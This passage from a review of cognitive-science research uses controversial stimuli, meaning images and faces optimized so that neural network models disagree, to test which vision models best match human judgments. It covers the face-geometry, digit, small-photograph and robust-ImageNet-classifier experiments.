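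Expected information gain also assumes that one of the candidate models is right. Kriegeskorte said in the interview with the Zuckerman Institute that his group usually finds all current models wrong, though some are clearly less wrong than others. In that case, a high probability for one model means only that it did better than the others on the list. *An Information-Theoretic Framework For Optimizing Experimental Design To Distinguish Probabilistic Neural Codes* (2026), which compares two theories of what populations of sensory neurons encode, notes a related limit of its method, which needs reasonable models of how the neurons respond. Building those models may take earlier experiments.

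### Six networks that judge faces

*Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* (Golan, Guo and colleagues, 2022) used Bayesian design to compare six neural networks as models of how different two faces look to people. Each layer of a network turns a face into a list of numbers, and the squared distance between the lists for two faces is that layer's prediction of how different they look. The pattern of these distances across many faces is the layer's representational geometry. The pairwise controversiality score does not apply here because it relies on conflicting class labels, and these models' predictions are distances.

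All six networks had the same architecture, VGG-16, an older design for image classification. They differed only in their training.

| Training task | Training images | What the network learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Object categorization | Photographs of objects | Choose among 1,000 kinds of object |
| Face identification | Photographs of faces | Choose among 8,631 people |
| Face identification | Synthetic faces | Choose among 8,631 invented people |
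| Autoencoding | Photographs of faces | Compress an image so that a second network can rebuild it |
| Autoencoding | Synthetic faces | Compress an image so that a second network can rebuild it |
| Inverse rendering | Synthetic faces | Recover the numbers from which a renderer made the face |

The synthetic faces came from the Basel Face Model, a graphics program based on 3D scans of real people. It builds a face from 199 numbers for shape, 199 for texture (the colouring of the surface) and 100 for expression, then renders it in a chosen pose and lighting. The inverse-rendering network learned to estimate all of those numbers, along with the pose and lighting, from the finished picture.

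In each trial, a participant saw six pairs of faces and arranged them along a vertical line from "identical" to "maximally different". A network's score was the correlation between its predicted distances and the participant's arrangement within each trial, averaged over 12 trials. The stimulus set therefore had 72 pairs, made from 144 different faces.

### The utility function

Golan and colleagues evaluated each set of faces without human data by using each network in turn to simulate the participants' judgments. A set is good if the network that generated the judgments predicts them better than any of the other five networks does.

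They trained every network three times from different random starts, which gave three instances of each. One instance supplies the simulated judgments, and another, the reference instance, makes the predictions. Let *r*(*m*, *n*) be the average correlation between the judgments simulated by network *m* and the predictions of the reference instance of network *n*. In its simpler form, the utility of a stimulus set is

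U = Σ_m p(m) · f( r(m, m) − max_{n≠m} r(m, n) )

where p(m) is the prior probability of network *m*, equal for all six. The expression in brackets is the margin by which the right network beats its best rival. If the simulated judgments correlate at 0.8 with the reference instance of the same network and at no more than 0.5 with any other network, the margin is 0.3. A negative margin means that the experiment would pick the wrong network.

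The function f(x) = −e^(−10x) makes the search concentrate on networks that are still hard to tell apart. Raising a margin from 0.3 to 0.6 increases f by less than 0.05, while raising one from −0.1 to 0 increases it by 1.72. A plain sum of the margins would favor the first change because it is larger, even though that margin was already well above zero and the other was negative.

A second instance is necessary because a network predicts its own distances perfectly, so r(m, m) would be 1 for any faces. The search could then exploit quirks of one trained network that the same training would not reproduce from another random start. Adding a second instance means the faces must reveal a property that both instances share and the rival networks lack.

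Layers complicate the comparison. Nobody knows in advance which layer, if any, corresponds to human judgments, so researchers commonly evaluate each network by its best layer. With 16 layers in each of six networks, there are 96 candidate representations. Treating them as 96 separate models would waste much of the experiment on telling neighbouring layers of the same network apart, though the question is which network is best. Golan and colleagues instead treat the layer as an unknown to average over:

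U = Σ_m p(m) Σ_l p(l | m) · f( max_k r(m, l; m, k) − max_{n≠m} max_k r(m, l; n, k) )

Layer *l* of network *m* now supplies the simulated judgments, and layer *k* predicts them. The right network and its rivals may each use whichever layer predicts best. As in T-optimality, the design has to separate the right model from the best prediction a rival can make. But nobody knows which model is right at the design stage, so the design treats each one as the right model in turn.

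The program adjusted the faces directly, using exact gradients calculated through the networks and an approximate version of the renderer. It searched over 57,312 numbers, 398 for the shape and texture of each of 144 faces, and kept every number within two standard deviations of the average face. At each step, it averaged the utility over ten slightly shifted and rescaled versions of the faces, which discouraged disagreements that depended on exact pixel positions. It ran for at most 1,000 steps.

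### Model recovery

Before recruiting people, an experimenter can check whether the planned experiment would identify the correct model if it were among the candidates. In a model-recovery simulation, one candidate generates artificial responses, and the experimenter analyses them as if they came from people. Recovery succeeds if the model that generated the responses also predicts them best. The experimenter repeats this with each model as the generator and calculates the proportion of successes, which for six models would be about 17% by chance.

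Golan and colleagues generated the responses with the third instance of each network, which had not been used to optimize the faces. They added increasing amounts of random noise and ran 2,000 simulations at each noise level. They could identify the network that generated the responses more accurately with the controversial faces than with either of two comparison sets, especially when there was noise.

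They also switched off parts of the procedure, one at a time, and repeated the simulations with ten new stimulus sets for each variant. Replacing f with the plain margin lowered recovery and made it less consistent between sets. Using one instance per network lowered recovery slightly. Averaging over the rivals was worse than comparing with the strongest one. Restricting the program to changing only the shape of the faces had the largest effect, reducing recovery dramatically, while restricting it to texture reduced recovery only slightly. The six networks evidently disagreed much more about texture than about shape.

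More data can't always make up for weak differences between models. In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) ran a recovery study with 20 vision models and a task in which people choose the odd one out of three photographs, drawn at random from a standard collection of 1,854. Researchers often compare models on such data by fitting a linear transformation to each model's representation, so that its distances match human judgments as closely as possible, and then testing it on new images. Avitan and Golan first fitted each model to 4.5 million human judgments and adjusted the randomness of the simulated choices to match how often people agree with one another, about two times in three.

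Each of the 20 models then generated artificial judgments, and all 20 were fitted to each set from scratch. The model that had generated the judgments won in fewer than 80% of the simulations, even with millions of judgments. The errors were systematic, with some models tending to win on data that others had generated. One cause was the fitting, which changed the models' representational geometries and made it easier for one model to reproduce another's judgments. The face study avoided this problem by using each layer's distances without fitted weights. Since the photographs in the odd-one-out task were random, the 80% figure doesn't measure how well flexible models could be identified using stimuli designed to separate them.

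### What people judged

Golan and colleagues tested random, systematic and controversial stimulus sets on 90 people, 30 for each set. The random set contained randomly paired faces drawn from the Basel Face Model. Each trial in the systematic set had one pair of identical faces, one pair as far apart as the limits allowed, and four pairs spaced evenly between those extremes. Each person did all 12 trials twice.

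To score a network against one person's judgments, Golan and colleagues chose the layer that best predicted the other 29 people's judgments, then measured that layer's correlation with the first person's judgments. Choosing the layer from that person's own data would have inflated the correlation.

On both the random and the systematic set, no network was significantly better than all the others. The systematic set's failure is more instructive because people's judgments were highly reliable, which is what experimenters usually want. The noise ceiling was therefore high, and all six networks came close to it. A set that runs from identical faces to extremely different ones is easy to put in order, both for people and for networks with quite different training. An experimenter who had tested any one of the networks alone on these faces would have had good reason to think it a successful model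 of face perception.

On the controversial set, the inverse-rendering network predicted people's judgments significantly better than each of the other five. The search had started from random faces, so the result might have depended on the particular set it produced. Golan and colleagues therefore generated a second controversial set from a different start and tested it on 30 more people. The same network again predicted judgments significantly better than all the others. They treat these scores as a comparison between networks rather than an absolute measure of each one's performance, since the faces were designed to magnify the networks' differences.

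Golan and colleagues acknowledge that the winner had favourable conditions. The Basel Face Model generated the test faces, and the inverse-rendering network had been trained to recover the same parameters that the search varied. Familiarity with synthetic faces can't explain its success, because two of the losing networks had also trained on faces from the Basel Face Model, but neither had been given the faces' parameters. If people judge how different two faces are in a way that tracks the Basel Face Model's measurements of shape and texture, a network trained to estimate those measurements would do well on these faces, whether or not human vision works by inverting a rendering process. The second controversial set doesn't answer this objection, because its faces also came from the Basel Face Model.

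Golan and colleagues also cite evidence from outside the experiment. Yildirim and colleagues had found some support for an inverse-rendering model in recordings from macaque brains. A more direct check would be to repeat the human experiment with faces from a generator that none of the networks had trained on. Golan and colleagues proposed using generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce images from photographs. If the inverse-rendering network still matched human judgments best on those faces, its training to recover the Basel Face Model's numbers would be a much less likely explanation.

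## Human judgments of controversial digits and small photographs

Two years before the face study, Golan and colleagues reported the first two experiments in which people judged controversial stimuli. Thirty people rated images on which nine digit classifiers disagreed, and sixty rated images on which seven classifiers of small photographs disagreed. In both experiments, the model that best predicted the ratings had learned what the images look like, not only how to label them. Golan and colleagues suggested that human recognition may therefore be partly generative. The digit results support this idea better than the photograph results.

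### The nine digit models

All nine models learned from MNIST. Four are ordinary discriminative networks, and two of these share a design called small VGG, a reduced version of VGG-16. One small VGG trained only on digits. The other also trained on letters, patches of photographs, and two kinds of scrambled digits, and learned to detect no digit in these images. Real digits made up only a fifth of its training set. The Predictive Coding Network and the Capsule Network are recurrent, which means they process the same image in several rounds.

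Two more networks are robust. One was trained with changes of up to 30% of the brightness range in every pixel. The other was trained with a limit of 2 on the total change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Turning four black pixels white would reach that limit, and so would much smaller changes to many pixels.

The seventh model classifies images with the decoder from the same trained Capsule Network. The decoder learned to redraw an image from the activity for the correct digit. Golan and colleagues had it redraw each test image ten times, once as a 0, once as a 1 and so on. The closer the version redrawn as a 7 came to the original, the higher the probability of a 7. The seventh model was model A in the opening example of two disagreeing classifiers, and model B was the small VGG that had trained on non-digits.

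The last two models are fully generative. The Gaussian kernel density model stores the training images. To score how well a new image fits the class of 7s, it computes the pixel-by-pixel distance *d* from the image to every stored 7 and averages e^(−*d*²/2σ²). The constant σ determines how quickly a stored image's influence fades with distance.

Analysis by Synthesis (ABS) has a variational autoencoder for each digit, which includes a decoder that turns a short list of numbers into an image. The decoder for 7s learned only from 7s, so changing the numbers changes the shape of the 7 it draws. To classify an image, ABS searches for the list that best reproduces the image with each of the ten decoders. It then estimates how probable the image is under each digit and favours the digit with the highest estimate.

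### The seven photograph models

For the second experiment, Golan and colleagues chose three ordinary discriminative networks: a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet and then on CIFAR-10, a Wide ResNet trained only on CIFAR-10, and a version of the Predictive Coding Network. They added two robust networks and a kernel density model. ABS reportedly doesn't work well on CIFAR-10, so they instead used the Joint Energy Model (JEM), which is part discriminative and part generative.

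JEM makes use of information that an ordinary softmax classifier ignores. Suppose a network with only two classes gives one photograph a logit of 5 for cat and 2 for horse, and gives another photograph logits of 1 and −2. Softmax depends only on the difference between the logits, which is 3 in both cases, so both photographs get a 0.95 probability of being a cat. JEM also treats the sum of the exponentials as a measure of how probable the image itself is:

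p(*x*) ∝ e^(cat logit) + e^(horse logit)

The sum is about 156 for the first photograph and 2.9 for the second, so JEM assigns the first a probability 55 times higher. JEM is trained both to predict labels correctly and to assign real photographs higher probability than images it generates itself.

The version of JEM that Golan and colleagues tested also adjusted its input in 20 small steps to raise p(*x*) before giving its answer. The Wide ResNet, which served as a control, had the same architecture and training code as JEM, but they set the weight of the generative objective to zero and left out the 20 steps.

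### The rating task

Each person in the digit experiment saw 720 controversial images and 100 real test digits in random order. For each image, they rated how likely each of the ten digits was to be present, on a five-point scale from 0 to 100%. The ratings didn't have to add up to 100%, so people could report two digits or none. They received no feedback. Golan and colleagues repeated 108 of the controversial images at the end to check that people's answers were consistent, and found no reason to exclude anyone.

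The photograph experiment had two groups of 30 people. Each group rated 60 real photographs and its own new set of 420 controversial images. In pilot runs, a minority of participants gave zero to every category whenever an image was not a natural photograph. Golan and colleagues therefore told participants that every image contained hints of at least one category, asked them to give at least 25% to any category an image reminded them of, and offered a five-dollar bonus for detecting hard objects well. Because these instructions discouraged people from reporting that they saw nothing, ratings of a meaningless image may show which category it faintly resembles, even if the person would not otherwise have recognized anything.

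### Scoring the models

Each person in the digit experiment gave 8,200 ratings, ten for each of 820 images. Golan and colleagues calculated the correlation between each person's ratings and a model's 8,200 output probabilities, then averaged the correlations over all 30 people.

A simplified case makes the scores easier to interpret. Suppose that on every image both the person and the model give 100% to one digit and 0% to the other nine, and that they choose the same digit on a share *q* of the images. The correlation is then

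r = (*q* − 0.1) / 0.9

A correlation of 0.70 would mean they agree on 73% of the images, and 0.43 would mean they agree on 49%. Real ratings are more graded, so these percentages are only a rough guide.

The difference between two models' scores could depend on which people took part or which images the search produced. Golan and colleagues checked this with a bootstrap. They built 100,000 datasets by drawing people and images at random from the originals, allowing repeats, and recalculated the difference in each. They counted a difference as significant if one model came out ahead in nearly all the datasets. They used a stricter threshold to account for the number of comparisons, 45 for the digits and 28 for the photographs, including those with the lower bound of the noise ceiling.

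### What people saw

Most of the images that the search produced to make two ordinary discriminative networks disagree were meaningless to people. These were fooling images, which a network classifies confidently even though people can't recognize anything in them. A classic fooling image misleads one network, but each of these misled both, and the two networks gave contradictory answers.

The small VGG that had trained on non-digits still detected digits in meaningless images. A lack of non-digits in training therefore doesn't fully explain its failure, although the four kinds it trained on cover very little of what a search can produce. Images for the two recurrent networks had more visible structure but were still mostly unrecognizable. When a pair included the robust network with a limit on total change, traces of digits appeared, and people tended to see the digit that network detected.

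By contrast, when Golan and colleagues paired a discriminative network with ABS, the kernel density model or the Capsule Network's reconstructions, the images almost always showed a recognizable digit, the one that the generative or reconstruction-based model detected. One image looks like a 7 to people, and ABS also detects a 7, but the small VGG detects a 3. When they set the three generative or reconstruction-based models against one another, human classifications most often matched ABS.

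A likely reason is that ABS gives a high probability to a 7 only if one of its decoders can generate something close to the image, so a search that starts from noise has to produce a visible 7. The small VGG, by contrast, responds to many patterns that don't look like digits, so the search can make it detect a 3 without producing a visible one.

The results for photographs were less clear. Pairs of ordinary discriminative networks again produced images without recognizable objects. When JEM was paired with the kernel density model, JEM's target was visible, and some of the images looked almost natural. When JEM was paired with a robust network, its target was often visible, but in some images people could see the robust network's target instead, or both targets, or neither.

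### Which models predicted the ratings

Golan and colleagues scored every digit model on all 720 controversial images, although each model was a target of the search in only 160 of them. We can't tell how a model would classify the other 560 by looking at them. The tables give the results from the paper's supplement.

| Digit model | Correlation, controversial images | Correlation, real digits | Correlation, all images | Errors on test digits |
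|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small VGG | 0.434 | 0.919 | 0.516 | 0.47% |
| Small VGG with non-digits | 0.498 | 0.918 | 0.592 | 0.59% |
| Predictive Coding Network | 0.490 | 0.921 | 0.567 | 0.42% |
| Capsule Network | 0.439 | 0.921 | 0.541 | 0.24% |
| Robust, limit on each pixel | 0.459 | 0.890 | 0.538 | 1.47% |
| Robust, limit on total change | 0.565 | 0.887 | 0.623 | 1.07% |
| Capsule Network, reconstructions | 0.566 | 0.912 | 0.643 | 0.29% |
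| Kernel density | 0.621 | 0.675 | 0.632 | 3.21% |
| Analysis by Synthesis | 0.671 | 0.779 | 0.699 | 1.00% |

ABS predicted people's ratings of the whole set significantly better than every other model. The Capsule Network made the fewest errors on test digits but ranked near last on the controversial images. Its two rows can be compared more directly than most because both come from the same trained network. Using the decoder's reconstructions instead of the usual outputs raised the correlation on controversial images from 0.439 to 0.566 and hardly changed the result on real digits.

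On real digits, however, ABS did worse than all seven models in the rows above kernel density. It labels 99% of test digits correctly, so wrong labels can't account for most of the shortfall. Its probabilities must vary from digit to digit in ways that people's ratings do not. When Golan and colleagues changed the mix of images by resampling, ABS led only if controversial images formed the vast majority, and these made up 88% of the images in the actual experiment.

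| Photograph model | Correlation, controversial images | Correlation, real photographs | Correlation, all images | Errors on test photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, ImageNet first | 0.166 | 0.894 | 0.302 | 4.37% |
| Wide ResNet | 0.162 | 0.795 | 0.268 | 6.22% |
| Predictive Coding Network | 0.208 | 0.812 | 0.274 | 6.66% |
| Robust, limit on each pixel | 0.340 | 0.696 | 0.387 | 12.97% |
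| Robust, limit on total change | 0.337 | 0.622 | 0.373 | 18.38% |
| Kernel density | 0.080 | 0.133 | 0.114 | 61.21% |
| Joint Energy Model | 0.351 | 0.827 | 0.434 | 9.71% |

JEM scored significantly higher than every other model on the full set of photographs and led for most mixes of controversial and real images. The two groups of participants, who saw different controversial images, gave nearly identical results. But on the controversial images alone, JEM's 0.351 was not significantly higher than the robust networks' 0.340 and 0.337. Its overall lead over them came largely from the real photographs, where they scored much lower. The VGG-16 pretrained on ImageNet best predicted ratings of the real photographs.

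Every model fell significantly below the lower bound of the noise ceiling in both experiments, and the gap widened as the proportion of controversial images increased. People therefore agreed with one another about these images in ways that none of the 16 models captured. The ranking of the models stayed similar when Golan and colleagues readjusted each model's confidence to fit the human ratings, and when they measured squared error instead of correlation, so poorly scaled probabilities don't explain the ranking.

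### Checks on the digit result

Besides being generative, ABS differs from its rivals in having a separate network for each digit. Golan and colleagues therefore gave the small VGG the same structure by training ten copies, each to detect one digit. The combined model had an error rate of 0.64%. When the search looked for images on which this model and ABS disagreed, people's classifications matched ABS completely. When it looked for images on which the combined model and the original small VGG disagreed, it could still produce images that didn't look like digits. Golan and colleagues suspect that having separate networks handicaps ABS, because the networks can't share features common to several digits.

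People may also recognize digits better because they have seen so many other things. To test this, Golan and colleagues trained a simple digit classifier on the output of each convolutional layer of a VGG-16 that had learned to classify ImageNet photographs. The best layer reached about 99% accuracy on the test digits. But images on which two of these classifiers disagreed did not resemble digits, and images on which one of them disagreed with ABS favoured ABS. Experience with photographs was evidently not enough to make a discriminative classifier behave like people, though it may still be necessary.

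ABS also kept its advantage when the search started from real digits instead of noise. Most images in which ABS detected a 3 still looked like a 3, and most in which it detected a 7 looked like a 7.

These three checks rely on looking at the images, without new human ratings. They make it unlikely that any one of these factors explains ABS's lead, but they don't measure how much each contributes.

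### Is human recognition partly generative?

Golan and colleagues presented generative inference in human vision as one interpretation of their results. In the Zuckerman Institute's interview, Kriegeskorte said more strongly that "generative computations play an important role in visual recognition". He said that rapid discriminative computation gives a rough guess within a fraction of a second, and that generative computation helps people learn more from less sensory data.

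The ratings of controversial digits are the best evidence for this view. The three models that classify by how well an image fits each digit scored highest, although the third scored only slightly higher than a robust network. Even the kernel density model, which crudely compares pixels and made more errors on test digits than any other model, outscored every discriminative network. This ordering would be surprising if generative training made no difference to how well a model matches human judgments.

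The results for photographs are harder to interpret. JEM beat the Wide ResNet, which has the same architecture, by 0.351 to 0.162 on controversial images. But JEM also had its 20 adjustment steps, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of generative training. Generative training also makes JEM more resistant to adversarial attacks, and the two robust networks, which had no generative training, matched human judgments about as well on the controversial photographs. The advantage may therefore come from anything that stops small changes to an image from altering the answer, such as modelling the images or adversarial training.

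ABS's results on real digits also count against the simplest form of the claim. A model that worked as human recognition does should do at least as well as its rivals on every set of images, and neither ABS nor JEM did. Human recognition might still combine the two kinds of computation, as Kriegeskorte now proposes, but so far many different models could satisfy that hypothesis.

### Text-to-image models as classifiers

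In 2020, generative classifiers worked well only on simple images. *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023) addressed the question using much larger models that normally generate pictures from text. Two of the three, Imagen and Stable Diffusion, are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. To classify a picture, the procedure adds noise to it and has the model restore it once for each class, with prompts such as "A bad photo of a dog" and "A bad photo of a clock". It then chooses the class whose restored image is closest to the original. The third model, Parti, calculates the probability of the picture given each prompt.

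Jaini and colleagues compared these models with 52 discriminative ones on 17 sets of altered pictures, such as silhouettes and blurred photographs, that 90 people had classified in a laboratory. One set combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape 96% of the time. The same figure was 99% for Imagen, 93% for Stable Diffusion and 92% for Parti, but only 21% for ResNet-50, a standard discriminative network.

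Error consistency measures whether a model and a person tend to fail on the same pictures. Suppose each is right 70% of the time. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be right or both be wrong on 58% of the pictures. If they match on 71%, the error consistency is (0.71 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.31. Imagen scored 0.31, the highest of any model. ViT-22B, a very large discriminative network, and Stable Diffusion both scored 0.26, and Parti scored 0.23. Error consistency between people was still considerably higher than between people and any model.

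Jaini and colleagues considered these findings consistent with the 2020 digit results. They also acknowledged that their models differed in size, training data and language components, so no single factor could account for the differences. In a control experiment, they trained and tested a ResNet-50 on images with the kind of noise that diffusion models learn to remove. Its preference for shape rose from 21% to 78% without any generative training, but its error consistency with people fell from 0.21 to 0.18. A preference for shape can therefore come from noise that hides fine texture, and it doesn't guarantee that a model makes the same errors as people.

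Other recent studies have compared generative and discriminative classifiers without comparing either to people. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) reports that generative classifiers do better on realistic benchmarks, including those whose images come from a different source than the training data, but that they require an impractical amount of computation to run. Although generative classifiers may take fewer shortcuts, they clearly take some. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) tested whether classifiers match colours to the right objects. With two objects in their natural colours, a diffusion classifier was right 21% of the time, against 11% for the baseline, and in 64% of cases it gave one object the other's usual colour. With a single object, it was right 78% of the time, against 96% for the baseline.

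### Varying only the training goal

Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, argue that earlier comparisons of generative and discriminative models are inconclusive because the models usually differ in so many other ways. They cite a 2026 study by Wolff and colleagues in which blurring the images given to a discriminative network reproduced part of the apparent advantage of generative models. They also cite a 2024 study by Linhardt and colleagues in which diffusion models predicted people's odd-one-out choices no better than standard ImageNet classifiers did.

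Their own experiment used JEMs and varied only α, the balance between the two training goals, from 0 (purely discriminative) to 1 (purely generative). For each kind of image, they trained 11 networks across this range with the same architecture and data. They then compared the networks with people in six ways, including judgments of how glossy a surface looks, uncertainty about ambiguous CIFAR-10 photographs, and which parts of a picture people find informative. A network with an intermediate α, often around 0.5, always matched people best.

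That pattern could be due to chance. Nine of the 11 networks are intermediate, so if the best network were picked at random for each comparison, it would be intermediate in all six about 30% of the time. The clustering around 0.5 is better evidence. The results also agree with JEM's lead over the Wide ResNet in 2020, since the JEM tested then combined both goals and the Wide ResNet had only the discriminative one.

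The poor results at α = 1 are weak evidence about ABS, however, because a JEM at that setting learns which images are probable without labels, whereas each of ABS's ten networks learned from labelled examples of a single digit. Chang Ortega and colleagues also relied on existing benchmarks, which weren't designed to make these 11 networks disagree. Images chosen because an intermediate network and another of the 11 classify them differently would better test whether people respond more like the intermediate one.

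## Human judgments where robust photograph classifiers disagree

In the 2020 experiment with small photographs, two robust networks predicted people's ratings of controversial images about as well as JEM did, although neither had generative training. Adversarial training alone may therefore give a network human-like category boundaries. The 2020 images could not settle this, because searches that paired two robust networks often produced fooling images. Reznik and colleagues tested the idea with the 1,008 BigGAN images described earlier, which all contain object-like forms.

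Two of the four robust classifiers, ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L, are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. The other two, ViT-B/16 and Swin-L, are transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how to combine information from them. The eight target classes were four animals (indigo bird, tailed frog, golden retriever and lion) and four vehicles (container ship, garbage truck, race car and military plane). Few people would confuse any two of these classes in an ordinary photograph.

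### The choice people made

Sixty people took part online, not counting four whom an automated check excluded for careless answers. Each person judged 168 of the images, which gave 10,080 judgments, or ten per image. For each image, people chose between two labels, one for each model's target class. If the search had made ResNet-101 detect a lion and Swin-L a race car, the labels were "lion" and "race car". People also reported whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. They had no time limit and didn't know that the labels came from two models.

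Reznik and colleagues treated whichever of the two labels had the higher logit as the model's answer. A model's agreement with a person is the share of images on which their answers match, and its overall score is the average over all 60 people.

In the 2020 study, people could report that they saw no digit. In this experiment, they had to pick a label even if the image resembled neither class, so only their confidence ratings could show that they recognized nothing in it.

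### Why the average had to be 50%

A model is targeted in an image if the search used the model's outputs to produce that image. Each model belonged to three of the six pairs and was therefore targeted in 504 images. The table shows each model's agreement with people on those images and its accuracy on real photographs.

| Model | Correct on unaltered photographs | Correct under attack | Agreement with people on targeted images |
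|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 42.2% | 51.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 60.1% | 50.8% |
| Swin-L | 79.7% | 62.3% | 49.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.7% | 49.7% | 48.6% |

All four scores are close to the 50% that random guessing would give. But the average had to be about 50% however good or bad the models were. On an image that divides models A and B, every human answer matches exactly one of them, so

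agreement of A + agreement of B = 100%

The six pairs contribute 600 percentage points in total. Each model's score is the average of its three pairs, so the four scores must add up to 600 / 3 = 200, apart from small effects of averaging within each person first. The scores in the table add up to exactly 200.

The experiment could only show how those 200 points split among the four models. Suppose one model had matched 86% of people's answers in each of its three pairs, and the other three had been evenly matched with one another. Each of those three would have scored 14% against the first model and 50% in its other two pairs, for an average of 38%. The actual averages ranged from 48.6% to 51.3%, with a margin of error of about four points, and none differed significantly from 50%.

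The models could have equal averages even if ResNet-101 beat ConvNeXt-L, ConvNeXt-L beat Swin-L and Swin-L beat ResNet-101, so Reznik and colleagues also checked each pair separately. The most uneven pair split 57.9% to 42.1%, and no pair differed significantly from an even split after correction for the six comparisons.

### Whether inconsistent answers hid a winner

People largely agreed with one another, so guessing does not explain why the models tied. The lower bound of the noise ceiling was between 85.0% and 86.8%, depending on which model's targeted images were counted, and every model was far below it.

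No model had a large lead even on the clearest images, so ambiguous images do not explain the lack of a winner. On images where all ten people chose the same label, the models' agreement with people ranged only from 45.3% to 54.5%. On answers that people rated as certain, it ranged from 48.0% to 52.6%, although other people's majority choice predicted at least 92.6% of those answers. People therefore sided firmly with one model on many images, but with each model about as often as with its opponent.

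Reznik and colleagues also ran a simulation to check whether the experiment could have identified a human-like model. They replaced the 60 participants with simulated ones whose choices were based on one of the four models, adding enough randomness that the simulated participants agreed with one another about as often as the real ones did. They did this for each model in turn. The model used to generate the choices always scored between 85.5% and 87.9% on its own targeted images. If any of the four had matched the real participants' choices this well, the experiment would have detected it with the same 1,008 images.

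However, the simulation doesn't cover the case in which all four models are equally close to human vision but each has its own flaws. Suppose two models agree with people on 99% of ordinary photographs and make different mistakes on the rest. A search for images on which they disagree will find images that one of them gets wrong. If it finds each model's mistakes equally often, both will score 50%. The tie shows that none of the four models was clearly closer to human judgment than the others, and that each rated the wrong label higher on about half of its targeted images, but it doesn't show how often the models depart from human judgment on other images.

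### Taking confidence into account

Counting matches gives a lucky guess as much weight as a confident answer. Reznik and colleagues therefore also used signed-rank cosine similarity (SRCS), which they adopted from a 2023 study of sentences. For each image, one label counts as positive and the other as negative. A person's answer becomes a number from −3 to +3, where the sign gives the choice and the size gives the confidence (3 for certain, 2 for hesitating and 1 for guessing). The model's number is the positive label's logit minus the negative label's logit.

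The analysis then ranks each set of numbers by size, from 1 for the smallest to *n* for the largest, and keeps the signs. Tied numbers share their average rank. If *r*ₕ is a person's signed rank for an image and *r*ₘ is the model's,

SRCS = Σ(*r*ₘ × *r*ₕ) / (1² + 2² + … + *n*²)

A score near 1 means that the model makes the same choices as the person and that both are most confident about the same images. A score near 0 means there is no systematic relationship between their judgments.

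Suppose a person's signed ranks for three images are 3, −2 and 1. One model has 3, −2 and −1, and another has −3, −2 and 1. Both models match the person's sign on two of the three images. The first scores (9 + 4 − 1) / 14 = 0.86 because its only mismatch is on the image that it and the person judged least confidently. The second scores (−9 + 4 + 1) / 14 = −0.29 because its mismatch is on the image that both judged most confidently.

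On targeted images, ConvNeXt-L scored 0.148 and ResNet-101 scored 0.102, both significantly above zero. Swin-L scored 0.074 and ViT-B/16 scored 0.021, which were not significantly above zero. All four scores were below the noise ceiling, whose lower bound for the full set of images was 0.736.

SRCS isn't subject to the 100% rule, so two opposed models can both have positive scores. Suppose people are certain about two images and agree with model A on the first and model B on the second. If each model's preference is stronger on the image where people agree with it than on the other, both models score 0.3, although each matches only one of the two answers. The small positive scores of the two convolutional networks therefore mean that the strength of their preferences contained some information about human judgments, even though their choices alone did not.

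### Images that targeted other models

The search for each image uses the answers of only two of the four models, so the other two are non-targeted for that image. These two can both agree or both disagree with people, so their scores don't have to average 50%. Each model was non-targeted for 504 images. On those images, the four models' agreement with people ranged from 64.6% to 72.0%, and all four scores were significantly above chance and significantly below the noise ceiling. ResNet-101, the least accurate and least robust of the four, agreed with people significantly more often than either transformer.

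The higher scores suggest that the search had largely found flaws specific to the targeted models. For example, Swin-L may wrongly classify an image as a race car when people and ResNet-101 both classify it as a lion. Testing a model only on images that target other models would miss many of its errors.

Reznik and colleagues then tested 17 more robust classifiers from RobustBench, a public leaderboard for adversarial robustness. They started with the 24 highest-ranked ImageNet models and removed seven that were the same as, or closely related to, the four used in the search. Agreement with people ranged from 60.7% to 73.2%, against a noise ceiling of 85.9% to 88.1%. The SRCS scores ranged from 0.278 to 0.516.

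Two people who saw the same image chose the same label 81.3% of the time, while a model and a person did so only 67.3% of the time. A score below the noise ceiling would not by itself show this gap, because the ceiling compares a model with the majority of several people, and one person may also differ from the majority. Two models agreed with each other 67.2% of the time, about as often as a model and a person did, so robust training had not given the 17 models one shared set of category boundaries.

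Non-targeted models also allow a fairer comparison with people, because nobody optimized the images against either the 17 models or the 60 participants. Kriegeskorte suggested in 2015 that each person's visual system may have its own vulnerabilities, which are hard to find because researchers can't run the same kind of search on a person. The 17 models still resemble the four targeted ones in architecture and training, so they may share some of the errors that the search exploited. The 67.3% figure applies to images designed to divide robust networks, and agreement on ordinary photographs could be much higher.

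### Whether more robust models agree more with people

Among the 17 additional models, agreement with people was not significantly related to model size, accuracy on unaltered photographs, or accuracy under attack. Reznik and colleagues conclude that further progress on RobustBench alone shouldn't be expected to make models more human-like on this kind of test.

With only 17 models, a rank correlation would have to be about 0.48 or stronger to be significant, even without correcting for multiple tests. All 17 were fairly robust, with accuracies between 42% and 64% under the attack used for this analysis. The experiment could therefore have missed a moderate relationship, or one that appears only when ordinary networks are included.

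*Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (Hoak, Li and McDaniel, 2025) also found a weak relationship in a broader comparison, which evaluated 118 vision models on 106 benchmarks of brain responses, human behaviour and performance on engineering tasks. Average scores on the brain benchmarks explained at most 13% of the variation in accuracy under attack. Average scores on the behavioural benchmarks explained 7.1% under the weakest attack and had no significant relationship with accuracy under the two stronger ones. Scores on many individual behavioural benchmarks were negatively correlated with accuracy under those stronger attacks. The attacks changed each colour value by at most 1 step on a scale of 255, much less than those used by Reznik and colleagues, so the two studies don't measure quite the same kind of robustness.

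### How far from a photograph robustness extends

We can express the four targeted models' training limit, 4 steps out of 255 per colour value, as a distance between images. Each input image had 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 values. If colour values are scaled from 0 to 1 and every one of them changes by the maximum amount, the distance between the original and altered images is

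√150,528 × 4/255 ≈ 6.1

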